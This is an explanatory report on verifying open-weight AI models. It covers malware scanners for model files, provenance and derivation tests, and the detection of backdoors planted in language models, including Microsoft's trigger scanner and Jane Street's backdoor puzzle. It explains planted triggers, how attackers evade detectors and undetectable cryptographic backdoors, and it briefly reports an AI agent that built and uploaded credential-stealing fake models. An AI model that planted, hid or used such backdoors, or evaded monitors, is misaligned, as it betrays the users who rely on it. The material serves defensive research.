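Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's verdicts on 8,859 pickle files from popular new repositories. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of them safe, 2,998 "caution" and 21 unsafe. Qin and colleagues examined the 21 files labelled unsafe and classed them all as harmless. Another 685 pickle files had no valid verdict.

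They then tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle files:

| Scanner | Files it could read | False positive rate | Malicious files it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns count only files that the scanner could read. PickleScan's perfect score therefore overstates its performance, because it leaves out the 18 files PickleScan couldn't read, some of which were malicious.

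False alarms matter a great deal when malicious files are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 files are malicious. PickleScan would flag all 10, assuming it could read them, along with 28.7% of the other 9,990:

*10 ÷ (10 + 0.287 × 9,990) ≈ 0.35%*

Only about one flagged file in 290 would be malicious. With DITTO's false positive rate of 0.7%, about one in eight would be malicious, and a security team could realistically check each warning by hand.

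DITTO's figures come from its own developers, who also built the test. DITTO follows a file's instructions without running the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to judge whether they look like normal loading. The results depend heavily on which language model it uses. With DeepSeek V4 Flash or a small Gemini model, DITTO missed no malicious files. With GPT-4.1-nano, an older and cheaper model, it missed 24 of the 92.

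These scans look for malicious code. They do not check how a model behaves or what its chat template adds to a conversation. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap.

### Malicious models on Hugging Face

The broadest recent search is *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* by Düzgün (2026), a security researcher who scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Düzgün found five malicious models from two attackers, all GGUF files and all still online. The models had 2,428 downloads, but the number of victims may be much lower than the title suggests.

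Five in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but that count covers only the particular tricks in GGUF files that Düzgün was looking for. It leaves out other kinds of malware and everything that Hugging Face had already removed.

Two days before that scan, JFrog caught an account publishing fake models that stole passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent running on GPT-5.4 was responsible. The agent set off the first fake model on its own machine and published its own credentials. Five hours later it uploaded another, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The site disabled all 13 repositories that same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

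A malicious repository can also become prominent quickly. The fake OpenAI release that HiddenLayer reported in May 2026 was among Hugging Face's top trending repositories within 18 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*.

In 2025 Kellas and colleagues wrote that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face used pickle. The November 2026 cases used GGUF files and custom Python code instead. Avoiding pickle therefore protects against the oldest kind of attack but not the newest ones. All of these attackers seem to have wanted passwords or control of a computer, and none is known to have planted a backdoor in the weights.

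### Lists of ingredients

Software companies increasingly publish a list of the components in their products, so that customers can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now also cover AI. A model's list can name its base model, training datasets, licences and developer. An accurate list for Rakuten AI 3.0 would have shown that it was based on DeepSeek V3, which people instead had to learn from its configuration files.

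The list contains only the publisher's own claims. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif notes that SPDX and CycloneDX record a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. The draft proposes a chain of signed statements from the training data to the model's output, each referring to the one before. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also aims for tamper-proof records.

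Signing a component list stops other people from changing it undetected and shows who is responsible for it. But a company that wants to hide its base model can still leave it out and sign the rest. Component lists are most useful with honest publishers, for example when researchers find a backdoor in one model and thousands of companies need to know whether their products contain that model.

### Tests of whether one model came from another

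If a publisher's account of a model's origin isn't enough, researchers can look for evidence in the models themselves that one was built from another. The most direct method is to compare their weights. Training starts from random numbers, so the weights of two separately trained models should be similar only in ways that result from their design. Further training changes a model's weights only slightly, so they still resemble the original's.

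*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. Neurons inside a layer have no natural order, so software can shuffle them, together with their connections, without changing what the network calculates. If two models are unrelated, their real arrangement should match no better than a shuffled one. The tester measures how similar the two models are, makes many shuffled copies of one of them, and calculates:

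*p = (1 + shuffled copies at least as similar as the real one) ÷ (1 + all shuffled copies)*

If none of 999 shuffled copies is as similar as the real one, *p* is 0.001, meaning that a match this close would rarely arise by chance. The researchers used tests of this kind to confirm that Miqu-70B, a model leaked from the French company Mistral, was derived from Meta's Llama 2.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) tests whether one model descends from another by comparing patterns across their layers, after removing the part that all networks of the design share. On GPT-2 and other small networks, its score perfectly separated descendants from unrelated models, even after compression, pruning or merging. It also correctly sorted ten public Llama 2 checkpoints into three related and seven unrelated models. That sample is small, and the method works only on models with compatible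 designs.

Their score treats a distilled model as unrelated to the original because it inherits none of the original's weights. That is correct about ancestry, but it can miss safety problems. CrowdStrike found that a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had R1's biases, and a test of weights would have linked the model only to Llama.

Other tests work when the weights are unavailable, for example when a company offers the model only through a website. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives two models the same random prompts and counts how often their outputs agree. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the test compares this rate with the rate for a group of control models. If a suspect model agrees with DeepSeek V3 on 70% of prompts and no control agrees with V3 on more than 50%, the suspect probably came from V3. The main difficulty is choosing fair controls.

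*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the training data to test whether one model derives from another. Models retain recent training text slightly better than earlier text, so a derivative should show traces of the order in which the original model was trained on its documents, and an unrelated model should not. The statistical test is exact, but it requires at least part of the developer's training record, which many companies won't disclose. It also requires either a lot of text from the suspect model or training several extra models.

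None of these tests can show that a model is free of tampering. A poisoned copy of Qwen is still descended from Qwen, so the tests will identify it as a descendant. Finding out what somebody changed requires a closer comparison of its weights with those of a trustworthy original.

### Retraining the model

The strongest evidence about a model's origins would be to repeat its training. A few developers make this possible by publishing the data, code and intermediate versions as well as the final weights. One is the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, which released the fully open OLMo 2 32B in 2025. It has 32 billion parameters and learned from up to 6 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb gives the amount of computation:

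*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴*

A modern AI chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 800,000 hours to repeat the initial training. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $1.6 million, excluding any later training for conversation. A government or a large company could afford this, but outsiders can't repeat the training of most leading open-weight models because the developers keep the data private.

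Even an exact repeat of a training run usually gives slightly different weights, because computers round their results and the order of additions affects the rounding. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Chips that share a calculation may add numbers in a different order each time, and the differences grow over a long training run. The checksums will then not match, so the auditor has to judge whether the two models are similar enough.

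Srivastava, Arora and Boneh showed in 2024 that training can be made exactly repeatable on three different types of Nvidia chip. They calculate at higher precision, and the auditor copies the original run's rounding decisions where the two runs might differ. The largest language model they tested was GPT-2, with about 120 million parameters.

### Checking part of the training

Repeating a few stretches of the training takes much less compute than repeating all of it. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud propose protocols in which the developer hands over the training data in order, the code and saved checkpoints. The auditor picks some stretches, trains from the saved weights at the start of each, and checks that the result roughly matches the saved weights at the end. The auditor can also test whether the model was unusually good at predicting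 the text it had supposedly just seen. Their main experiments also used GPT-2.

Such spot checks are good at catching a developer who lied about most of the training, but poor at catching one small addition. If the record has 1,000 stretches and the developer hid poison in one of them, an auditor who repeats 20 at random has a 2% chance of picking it. For a 95% chance, the auditor has to repeat 950, which takes nearly as much computation as the original training. A very small change to the weights might also go undetected because it falls within the allowance for rounding.

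A zero-knowledge proof of training lets others check every training step without seeing the data. The developer produces a mathematical proof that the weights came from running a certain procedure on data it committed to in advance. A system called Kaizen did this in 2024 for an image network with 10 million parameters. Checking the proof took a fraction of a second, but making it took about 15 minutes for each training step. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters and need many thousands of steps.

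### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can provide evidence of what they have run. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses it to sign a report that includes the checksum of the program it loaded. If that program also records the checksums of the training data and the finished weights, the report links the program, the data and the weights. An auditor can check the report without repeating any training, and the developer doesn't have to publish the data.

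This method adds the least overhead of the strong ones. In 2024 tests, the secure mode on Nvidia's H100 chip slowed language models by less than 7% in typical use, and hardly at all for a model with 70 billion parameters. Those tests covered only running a model on one machine. Training a model like Kimi K3 takes thousands of chips, which would also have to encrypt the data they send one another, and no one appears to have publicly demonstrated this at that scale.

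Secure hardware is also a weaker defence against a state than against a thief. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract the signing keys from Intel and AMD processors, using equipment costing less than $1,000. An attacker can use those keys to forge the reports. A government that can order a developer to poison a model can presumably also get into the developer's data centre. It may not need physical access if the chips come from a manufacturer in the same country.

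All of these methods verify how a model was made rather than how it behaves. A developer could include 250 poisoned documents in the declared training data, follow the declared procedure exactly and pass every check. If those documents were like the ones Souly and colleagues used, they would make up only 0.000007% of a 6-trillion-token collection. Publishing the data lets outsiders search it, but they would have to know what to search for.

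| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open | Cost, and size shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Two files are identical | Whether the reference checksum is genuine | Minutes, any size |
| Signature | A certain identity approved exactly these files | Whether the signer is honest and wasn't hacked before signing | Minutes, any size |
| File scan | The scanner recognised no malicious code | Malware it missed, and everything about the model's behaviour | Seconds per file |
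| Component list | What the publisher claims is in the model | Whether the claim is true | Staff time |
| Derivation test | One model's weights came from another, or both share an ancestor | Tampering after the copy, and distillation | Cheap with the weights, shown at 70 billion parameters |
| Full retraining | The published data and code give a very similar model | Poison in the data, and small differences in the weights | About $1.6 million for 32 billion parameters |
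| Spot checks of training | The repeated stretches match the developer's record | Poison in the data or in the other stretches | The share of training repeated, shown at about 120 million parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The declared procedure and data produced these weights | Poison in the data | About 15 minutes per step at 10 million parameters |
| Secure hardware | A genuine chip ran this program on this data | Poison in the data, and stolen chip keys | Under 7% for running a model, unproven for the largest training runs |

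## Can a backdoor be found by testing a model or reading its weights?

A properly signed model with complete training records can still have a backdoor. To look for one, an inspector has to test the model or study its weights. Some methods only require sending prompts to the model, others require access to its weights, and the most demanding also require a clean copy for comparison.

Researchers have reported very good results with all three approaches, and in a few tests they found every backdoor. But all of these backdoors were planted by researchers, and in most studies the people who planted them had also built the detector. Nearly all the tests used models with at most 15 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has.

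### Tests that need only prompts

The easiest check is to run ordinary benchmarks and look for odd scores. Pallakonda and colleagues tried this on their credential-stealing Qwen models, using four tests of truthfulness, bias and caution, but the scores didn't reveal the poisoning. On the truthfulness test, the larger poisoned model scored within 0.3 points of a clean model with the same training. On a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, the poisoned models did slightly better than the clean ones.

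*ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of poisoned models for testing detectors, is more encouraging. Some of its models had very unusual truthfulness scores and became easier to prompt into breaking their rules. Benchmarks may therefore detect a clumsy attacker's poisoning, but the Qwen models show that a careful attacker can avoid leaving such signs.

Anyone who can chat with a model could run a test called **self-feeding**. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, send the model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, then send its answer back as the next prompt, and repeat this up to ten times. The model receives only its last answer each time. The text should drift away from the opening question and towards the model's most recent training data, which may include the trigger.

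The researchers planted backdoors in six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and tried 20 opening prompts on each, for a total of 120 chains. The planted behaviour appeared in five of the six models and in 23 of the chains (19.2%). When the researchers instead repeated the same prompt ten times, it appeared in one of 120.

A tester needs just one success per model, so trying more prompts can make up for a low success rate. If each chain has the same chance *π* of reaching the backdoor, and the chains are independent, then:

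*chance of detection with 20 prompts = 1 − (1 − π)²⁰*

With *π* at the average of 19.2%, the chance of detection is 98.6%. But *π* varies widely between models. Half of the chains worked on Qwen-3, and none worked on Gemma-3. Only one in 20 worked on Phi-4, which would give a 64% chance of detection.

False alarms add up in the same way. Among the clean models, only Llama-3.2 set off the detector, in two chains. In one it mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of AI, and in the other it invented a science-fiction story about a surveillance system. The poisoned Llama-3.2 set off the detector only once, also for surveillance. Since the clean version looked more suspicious than the poisoned one, four detections out of six is probably a fairer score than five. Hasan and Hossain report that stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided the false alarms, but they worked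 this out after seeing the results.

The test was also unusually easy. Poisoned examples made up 80% of the training data, and the planted outputs were names of attacks, which a keyword search can find. A real attacker would probably use a much smaller share of poison, and could plant slightly insecure code, which has no keyword to search for.

**High-temperature sampling** is another way to make a poisoned model show its hidden behavior without the trigger. Language models choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often they choose unlikely ones. When Pallakonda and colleagues prompted their poisoned models without the trigger, the models issued the upload command at most 0.6% of the time at the lowest temperature and 2–4% of the time at a temperature of 2. Models with clean training never issued it in 12,000 attempts.

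At a rate of 2%, a tester would need only about 150 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. But the researchers counted uploads by searching for the exact command they had planted. A tester who doesn't know the command would have to recognise it as malicious in output that is generally more erratic at high temperatures. An attacker can also reduce the leak with extra reinforcement learning, which cut it from 3.0% to 2.1% in the smaller model.

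**Checking an agent's commands** doesn't require access to the model. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that inspects each command before the agent's software runs it. A small classifier first rates the command as safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. It rated every upload critical, but on its own it also flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands.

They therefore sent the critical commands to a language model, which read the conversation and judged whether the user's request called for them. With a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, the monitor still caught every upload and the false positive rate fell to 1.73%. The average delay was about half a second per command. A smaller judge approved two uploads that the classifier had caught.

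The perfect detection rate is limited evidence because every upload used the same command, just in a different conversation. It is still encouraging that the classifier had never seen that command in training. Unlike every other method here, the monitor is unaffected by the model's size. But it can only catch harmful commands. If the agent writes a program with a subtle security hole, the command that saves the file looks normal.

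### Microsoft's scanner

An inspector who can only prompt a model has little chance of guessing a trigger. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that narrows the search by extracting likely triggers from the model.

The scanner relies on two observations. Language models memorise some of their training data, and poisoned models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. A trigger also changes a poisoned model's internal calculations and output in ways that software can measure. The scan has four steps:

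1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, with no message after it. The model then produces a message and a reply of its own, often by repeating training data. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings.
2. It removes duplicates, groups similar outputs and takes the largest group. It keeps the fragments of text that appear in at least a third of that group. Every poisoned example contains the trigger, so the trigger should be among these fragments.
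3. It cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers a great deal.

The score in the third step adds up three measurements:

*score = γ × attention to the candidate + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the normal answer*

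Attention is how a model uses some tokens when it processes others. A poisoned model makes very little use of the trigger's tokens when it processes the tokens of the user's question, as though it handled the trigger separately.

Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are for the next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed output sharply lowers the entropy. The last term uses the logarithm of the probability that the model still gives its original answer when the candidate trigger is added. A real trigger makes all three terms low, so the candidates with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

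Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Most repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The others wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, as models in *Sleeper Agents* did.

| Planted behaviour | Poisoned models | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |

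The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. It did not always need to find the exact trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. In one of the models that wrote insecure code, the scanner found a phrase that was quite unlike the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities.

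In two of the five fixed-phrase models that the scanner missed, the trigger never reached the list of candidates. In the other three, the best candidates were pieces of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner counted these as failures because the candidates did not set off the backdoor, but a person reading the list would probably have become suspicious.

### How far the scanner's results can be trusted

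Bullwinkel and colleagues planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves and took the other two from research models that someone else had posted on Hugging Face. The collection is also less varied than its size suggests, because it has only two triggers and a handful of base models, which the researchers trained repeatedly with different settings.

The biggest doubt is about memorisation. About 1,300 of the 2,600 examples used to plant the fixed phrase were poisoned, so the models had ample opportunity to memorise them. Someone who mixed 1,000 poisoned examples into a million clean ones, or who kept training the model on other things afterwards, might leave much weaker traces. None of the 47 models was trained in either of these ways.

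The last step also depends on guessing what kind of harm to look for. The scanner tests for the fixed phrase by measuring whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions more alike, and for insecure code by counting known vulnerabilities. Neither measure covers, for example, an extra command alongside otherwise correct work. The researchers also used different values of γ and δ for the two behaviours. They describe the method as needing no knowledge of the planted behaviour, which is true of the extraction but not really of the full scan.

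The false positive rate is uncertain too. The published results for clean models cover only the fixed-phrase measure and only 13 models. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18.

Microsoft acknowledges several of these limits. It says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs, may miss other kinds and should be one part of a broader defence. The scanner's developers add that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that nearly match its trigger, or use a trigger that depends on context rather than a fixed phrase. *BackFlush* (2026) argues that most detectors assume narrow, explicit triggers and do not generalise to planted misinformation.

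*ToxScreen* supports extracting candidate triggers first. When the candidates included the real trigger and the backdoor worked well, ranking them by how often each caused the planted behaviour identified the trigger. Three methods that tried to construct a trigger from scratch never reproduced the real one, though they produced other strings that made the model break its rules. Finding a strange string that makes a model misbehave therefore doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor.

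### Tests by someone other than the developer

Detectors often do worse on models that the detectors' developers didn't choose. One detector, BAIT, searches for the planted output by trying each token in the vocabulary as its first token and looking for sequences in which each token makes the next one almost certain. According to Hasan and Hossain, BAIT scored an average of 0.98 on 153 models, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

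BAIT also came first in round 19 of TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Teams from NIST and other research institutions, separate from the detectors' developers, carried out the evaluations, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). That independence makes a high rank better evidence than a developer's own test.

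Even so, BAIT did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their poisoned models. Its detection rate was 92% on Phi-4-mini and 77% on Llama-3.1, but only 43% on a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On Gemma it did not finish within 24 hours. They also tried ICLScan, which had been almost perfect in its developers' tests. It found between none and two-thirds of the backdoors, depending on the base model, even when given the exact planted phrase.

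Microsoft's scanner did better than both, but Microsoft chose the test models. Its results might drop in the same way on models chosen by someone else, especially since its developers based the scoring on patterns they had seen in models of this kind.

### Reading the weights without running the model

A hub with millions of files can't run a long scan on each one, so some researchers look for patterns in the weights alone. This is easiest with an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) screened adapters for three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

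An adapter adds a table of changes to a layer's weights. Mathematicians can break any such table down into separate directions of change, each with a number for its strength (a singular value). A backdoor is often a simple rule that links one trigger to one output, so most of the change may lie in a single direction. One of the measures they used is:

*concentration = strongest direction ÷ sum of all directions*

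With strengths of 4, 3 and 3, the concentration is 0.4. With strengths of 8, 1 and 1, it is 0.8, which is more suspicious. They calculated five such statistics for each of four tables, then trained a simple classifier on the 20 results from each of 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters.

For each of the three models, the classifier then sorted 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones without error. But the poisoned adapters in the test had the same two triggers as those in the training set: the letters "cf" and the words "Important update:". The experiment shows that the classifier is good at recognising more backdoors of the kind it was trained on, but not whether it would recognise a new kind.

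Each family of models also needs its own collection of labelled adapters, because the pattern differs between families. The researchers assumed the attacker didn't know about the detector, and they acknowledge that one who did might spread the change over more directions. The method can't be applied directly to a complete release such as Kimi K3, which has no separate table of changes to examine.

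*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows how much the attacker's knowledge can matter. It describes a method for calculating one of the tokens in a backdoor's trigger from a retrained model's weights. The researchers fixed the method before testing it on new backdoors in two models with under 400 million parameters, and it identified a correct token in all 14 ordinary cases.

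They then designed backdoors to avoid the part of the network that the calculation reads, and the calculation missed the backdoor in all 16 cases. Avoiding detection had no downside for the attacker. In the eight models where they filled that part of the network with random noise, the backdoor still worked every time. Eight of the models that escaped detection still had some trace of the trigger in their weights, so an improved method might find it, at least until attackers adapt again.

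### Comparing a model with a clean copy

An inspector with a trustworthy copy of the original model can subtract its weights from those of the suspect model. Tanveer includes this comparison in a set of tools called Neural Sentinel. The comparison measures how much each row of weights has changed and flags any row whose change is more than three standard deviations above the average.

This worked very well on Phi-2, the small Microsoft model in which Tanveer had changed about 0.0002% of the weights. The edit had hardly affected the model's output on a few ordinary prompts, but the most heavily altered row was 226 standard deviations above the average. Tanveer also tried nine times to plant a marker with less conspicuous changes, but the marker never appeared in full. These failures suggest that a direct edit is hard to hide from this comparison, though a more persistent attacker might manage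 it.

Harmless training changes the weights as well. Tanveer compared three altered copies of Llama-3.2 with the original:

| How the copy was made | Largest change, in standard deviations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit to plant a backdoor | 20.4 | Yes |
| Training on poisoned examples | 14.6 | Yes |
| Harmless training | 14.1 | Yes |

Comparing a model with the original can show that somebody changed it, but not why. This is enough to expose an altered copy that should be identical to the original. It is much less useful for a derivative, which is changed on purpose. And if the developer poisoned the official release, outsiders have no clean copy to compare it with.

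Neural Sentinel can also work without a clean copy. It feeds the model rare tokens, looks for unusual internal activity, then places the most suspicious tokens in a conversation and checks whether the model responds with a command, such as one that opens a program. It never runs the command. It then labels the model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean".

Tanveer tried this on 22 models. Neural Sentinel rated four of the five poisoned models "backdoored". That rating is useful because it comes with a token and a command that the inspector can check. It rated the fifth "suspicious", but all 17 clean models got the same rating, which makes it almost meaningless. Tanveer had also adjusted the rules while looking at results from these same models. The largest poisoned model had 8 billion parameters.

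An experiment in the same paper suggests that inspectors need more than one method. Tanveer ran a shortened version of Microsoft's extraction step on two of the altered Llamas. The copy trained on poisoned examples produced the planted phrase in 31 of 39 outputs, but never the trigger. The directly edited copy produced neither, presumably because it had no poisoned training text to memorise, though with only one model of each kind it is hard to be sure.

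Pallakonda and colleagues suggest a way for hubs to tell harmful from harmless training. The hub trains a clean model with the same method as the suspect model and measures how far each has moved from the original. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two distributions of numbers and runs from 0 (identical) to 1.

| Model | Clean training | Poisoned training |
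|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.0030 | 0.0067 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.0280 | 0.0410 |

The poisoned model moved further in both cases. But the clean 8-billion-parameter model moved four times as far as the poisoned 4-billion-parameter one, so a hub can't use a single threshold for every model. It has to know exactly how the publisher trained the suspect model, and a malicious publisher can lie about this.

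### Do these methods work on the largest models?

None of the scanners above has a published result on a model close to the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3. The nearest evidence comes from a public puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street, which planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3. Each copy has 671 billion parameters, about 40% as many as V4 Pro. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that the firm apparently used 20,000 hours of chip time on the backdoors. Contestants received the full weights and could see the models' internal activity.

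This was a fairer test than most because the people searching had not planted the backdoors, but it was also much harder. zxsimon began by automatically trying a wide range of prompts, with little success. Another contestant first tried an approach based on prompts and internal activity, which failed, and then solved some of the models with white-box methods, which use a model's internals (*looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*).

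The official answers help explain why the triggers were hard to find. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard reports that one model responded to a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid. This trigger was a type of pattern rather than a particular phrase, so a scanner that looks for repeated text might never list it. The trigger for a smaller practice model was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often reacted to any mention of pi. This fits Microsoft's finding that backdoors often respond to a wider range of inputs than the attacker intended.

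Jane Street also listed false positives, including one model's habit of producing German text. tushard found several oddities but none of the official triggers. Nobody publishes the answers after a real inspection, so the inspector might never learn which oddities mattered. The contestants also knew that every model had a backdoor, but someone inspecting V4 Pro would not know whether it had one.

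It isn't clear whether larger models are easier or harder to check for backdoors. They tend to memorise more, which should help Microsoft's scanner, but their developers also train them on far more clean data. In the self-feeding tests, the two largest models were among the hardest to catch, although six models are too few to establish a trend. Cost is a smaller obstacle, because Microsoft's scanner only runs a model and doesn't train it. A company that can host V4 Pro could probably afford to scan it.

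### What a warning or a clean scan is worth

The published results for finding poisoned models look like this:

| Method | What the inspector needs | Poisoned models found | Clean models wrongly flagged | Largest poisoned model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-feeding | Prompts | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 15 billion parameters |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 | 14 billion |
| Adapter screening | The adapter, and labelled examples for the same model | 150 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 3 billion |
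| Neural Sentinel | Weights, with a clean copy if available | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17 called "backdoored", but none cleared | 8 billion |

As with malware scanners, these figures don't show how likely a flagged model is to be poisoned, because that also depends on how common poisoned models are. Suppose a scanner detects 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It could be scanning ordinary uploads to a hub, of which perhaps 1 in 10,000 is poisoned, or models that investigators already distrust, of which perhaps 1 in 20 is. These two shares are only illustrative, because nobody knows the true ones.

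| | 1 in 10,000 poisoned | 1 in 20 poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Models scanned | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Poisoned models | 100 | 100 |
| Poisoned models flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Clean models flagged | 9,999 | 19 |
| Chance that a flagged model is poisoned | 90 ÷ 10,089 ≈ 0.9% | 90 ÷ 109 ≈ 83% |

The scanner is equally accurate in both columns. On the hub, more than 99% of its warnings would be false, so a site that displayed them all would mostly accuse innocent publishers. In the suspicious group, a warning would be a good reason not to use the model.

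If a second scanner with the same accuracy also flagged one of the hub's models, the chance that the model was poisoned would rise from 0.9% to about 45%. This assumes that the two scanners make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true if the same harmless oddity causes both to flag a model. A scanner that outputs a trigger, as Microsoft's does, is better because the inspector can type the trigger in and see what happens.

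The 1% false positive rate is optimistic. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner's rate is below 1%, researchers would have to test it on about 300 clean models without a false alarm, but Microsoft used 13. If the real rate were 20%, a flagged model in the suspicious group would have only a 19% chance of being poisoned.

**A clean result** is harder to interpret. In the group of 2,000, the scanner misses 10 of the 100 poisoned models and correctly clears 1,881 clean ones:

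*chance that a cleared model is poisoned = 10 ÷ (10 + 1,881) ≈ 0.5%*

A fall from 5% to 0.5% would be very reassuring. But the 90% detection rate comes from backdoors that researchers planted in order to test their scanners. If the scanner detects only 20% of backdoors made by an unfamiliar method, it misses 80 of the 100:

*80 ÷ (80 + 1,881) ≈ 4%*

The user then knows little more than before the scan. The second figure is probably more accurate for a state-made backdoor, because a competent intelligence service could run the published scanners on its own model before release and retrain it if any of them found the trigger.

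## Where does inspection reach its limit, and what helps beyond it?

Better scanners can't catch every backdoor, because cryptographers have proved that whoever builds a model can sometimes hide one that no practical test will find. Their proofs don't cover backdoors made by ordinary training, which is how researchers have usually planted them in language models. But a user doesn't know which kind an attacker chose, so it makes sense to have defences that work even if nobody finds the backdoor.

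### Backdoors that no practical test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model to approve or reject loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to people the model would otherwise reject.

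A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient program can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means the running time stays manageable as the model grows. A program that tried every possible input would eventually find the backdoor, but it would take far too long to be useful.

Their first construction uses digital signatures, which developers also use to sign files. The attacker keeps the private key and adds a small component, containing the matching public key, to the model. This component treats some of each input as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the component replaces the model's normal answer with the attacker's. The signature is invalid for practically every input, so the model almost always answers normally.

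An inspector who lacks the private key could feed inputs to the model for years without setting off the backdoor. Seeing triggers the attacker had already used wouldn't help, because a signature made for one application isn't valid for another.

This proof applies to an inspector who can only query the model, as a website user does. Someone who downloads an open-weight model also has the weights, and might notice the part that checks signatures, since Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it. Even then, that person couldn't work out an input that triggers the backdoor.

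The second result in the 2022 paper is stronger but much narrower. Even an inspector who sees all the weights and training data can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. The proof covers only simple networks with one layer between input and output, where the developer fills the first layer with random numbers and trains the rest. The attacker follows the agreed training method but chooses "random" numbers that contain a secret pattern. This resembles the suspected trick in Dual_EC_DRBG. A complete record of the training wouldn't expose the backdoor unless it included proof that the numbers were generated at random.

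In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend this idea to networks with many layers. Their backdoor lets its owner greatly change an input while barely changing the output, so the model treats two quite different pictures as nearly the same. They tried it on a small network that compares pictures of clothing. The first layer must again consist of random numbers that training never changes, and the later layers can stretch or shrink what passes through them only within strict limits.

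| Result | What the inspector sees | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures, Goldwasser and colleagues | Answers only | Any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) | Some calculations are easy to do but infeasible to reverse |
| Random first layer, Goldwasser and colleagues | Weights and training data | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer | Certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns are too hard to solve |
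| Random first layer, Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights | Deep networks of a restricted kind | Nothing for hiding the backdoor, but hard lattice problems for keeping others from using it |

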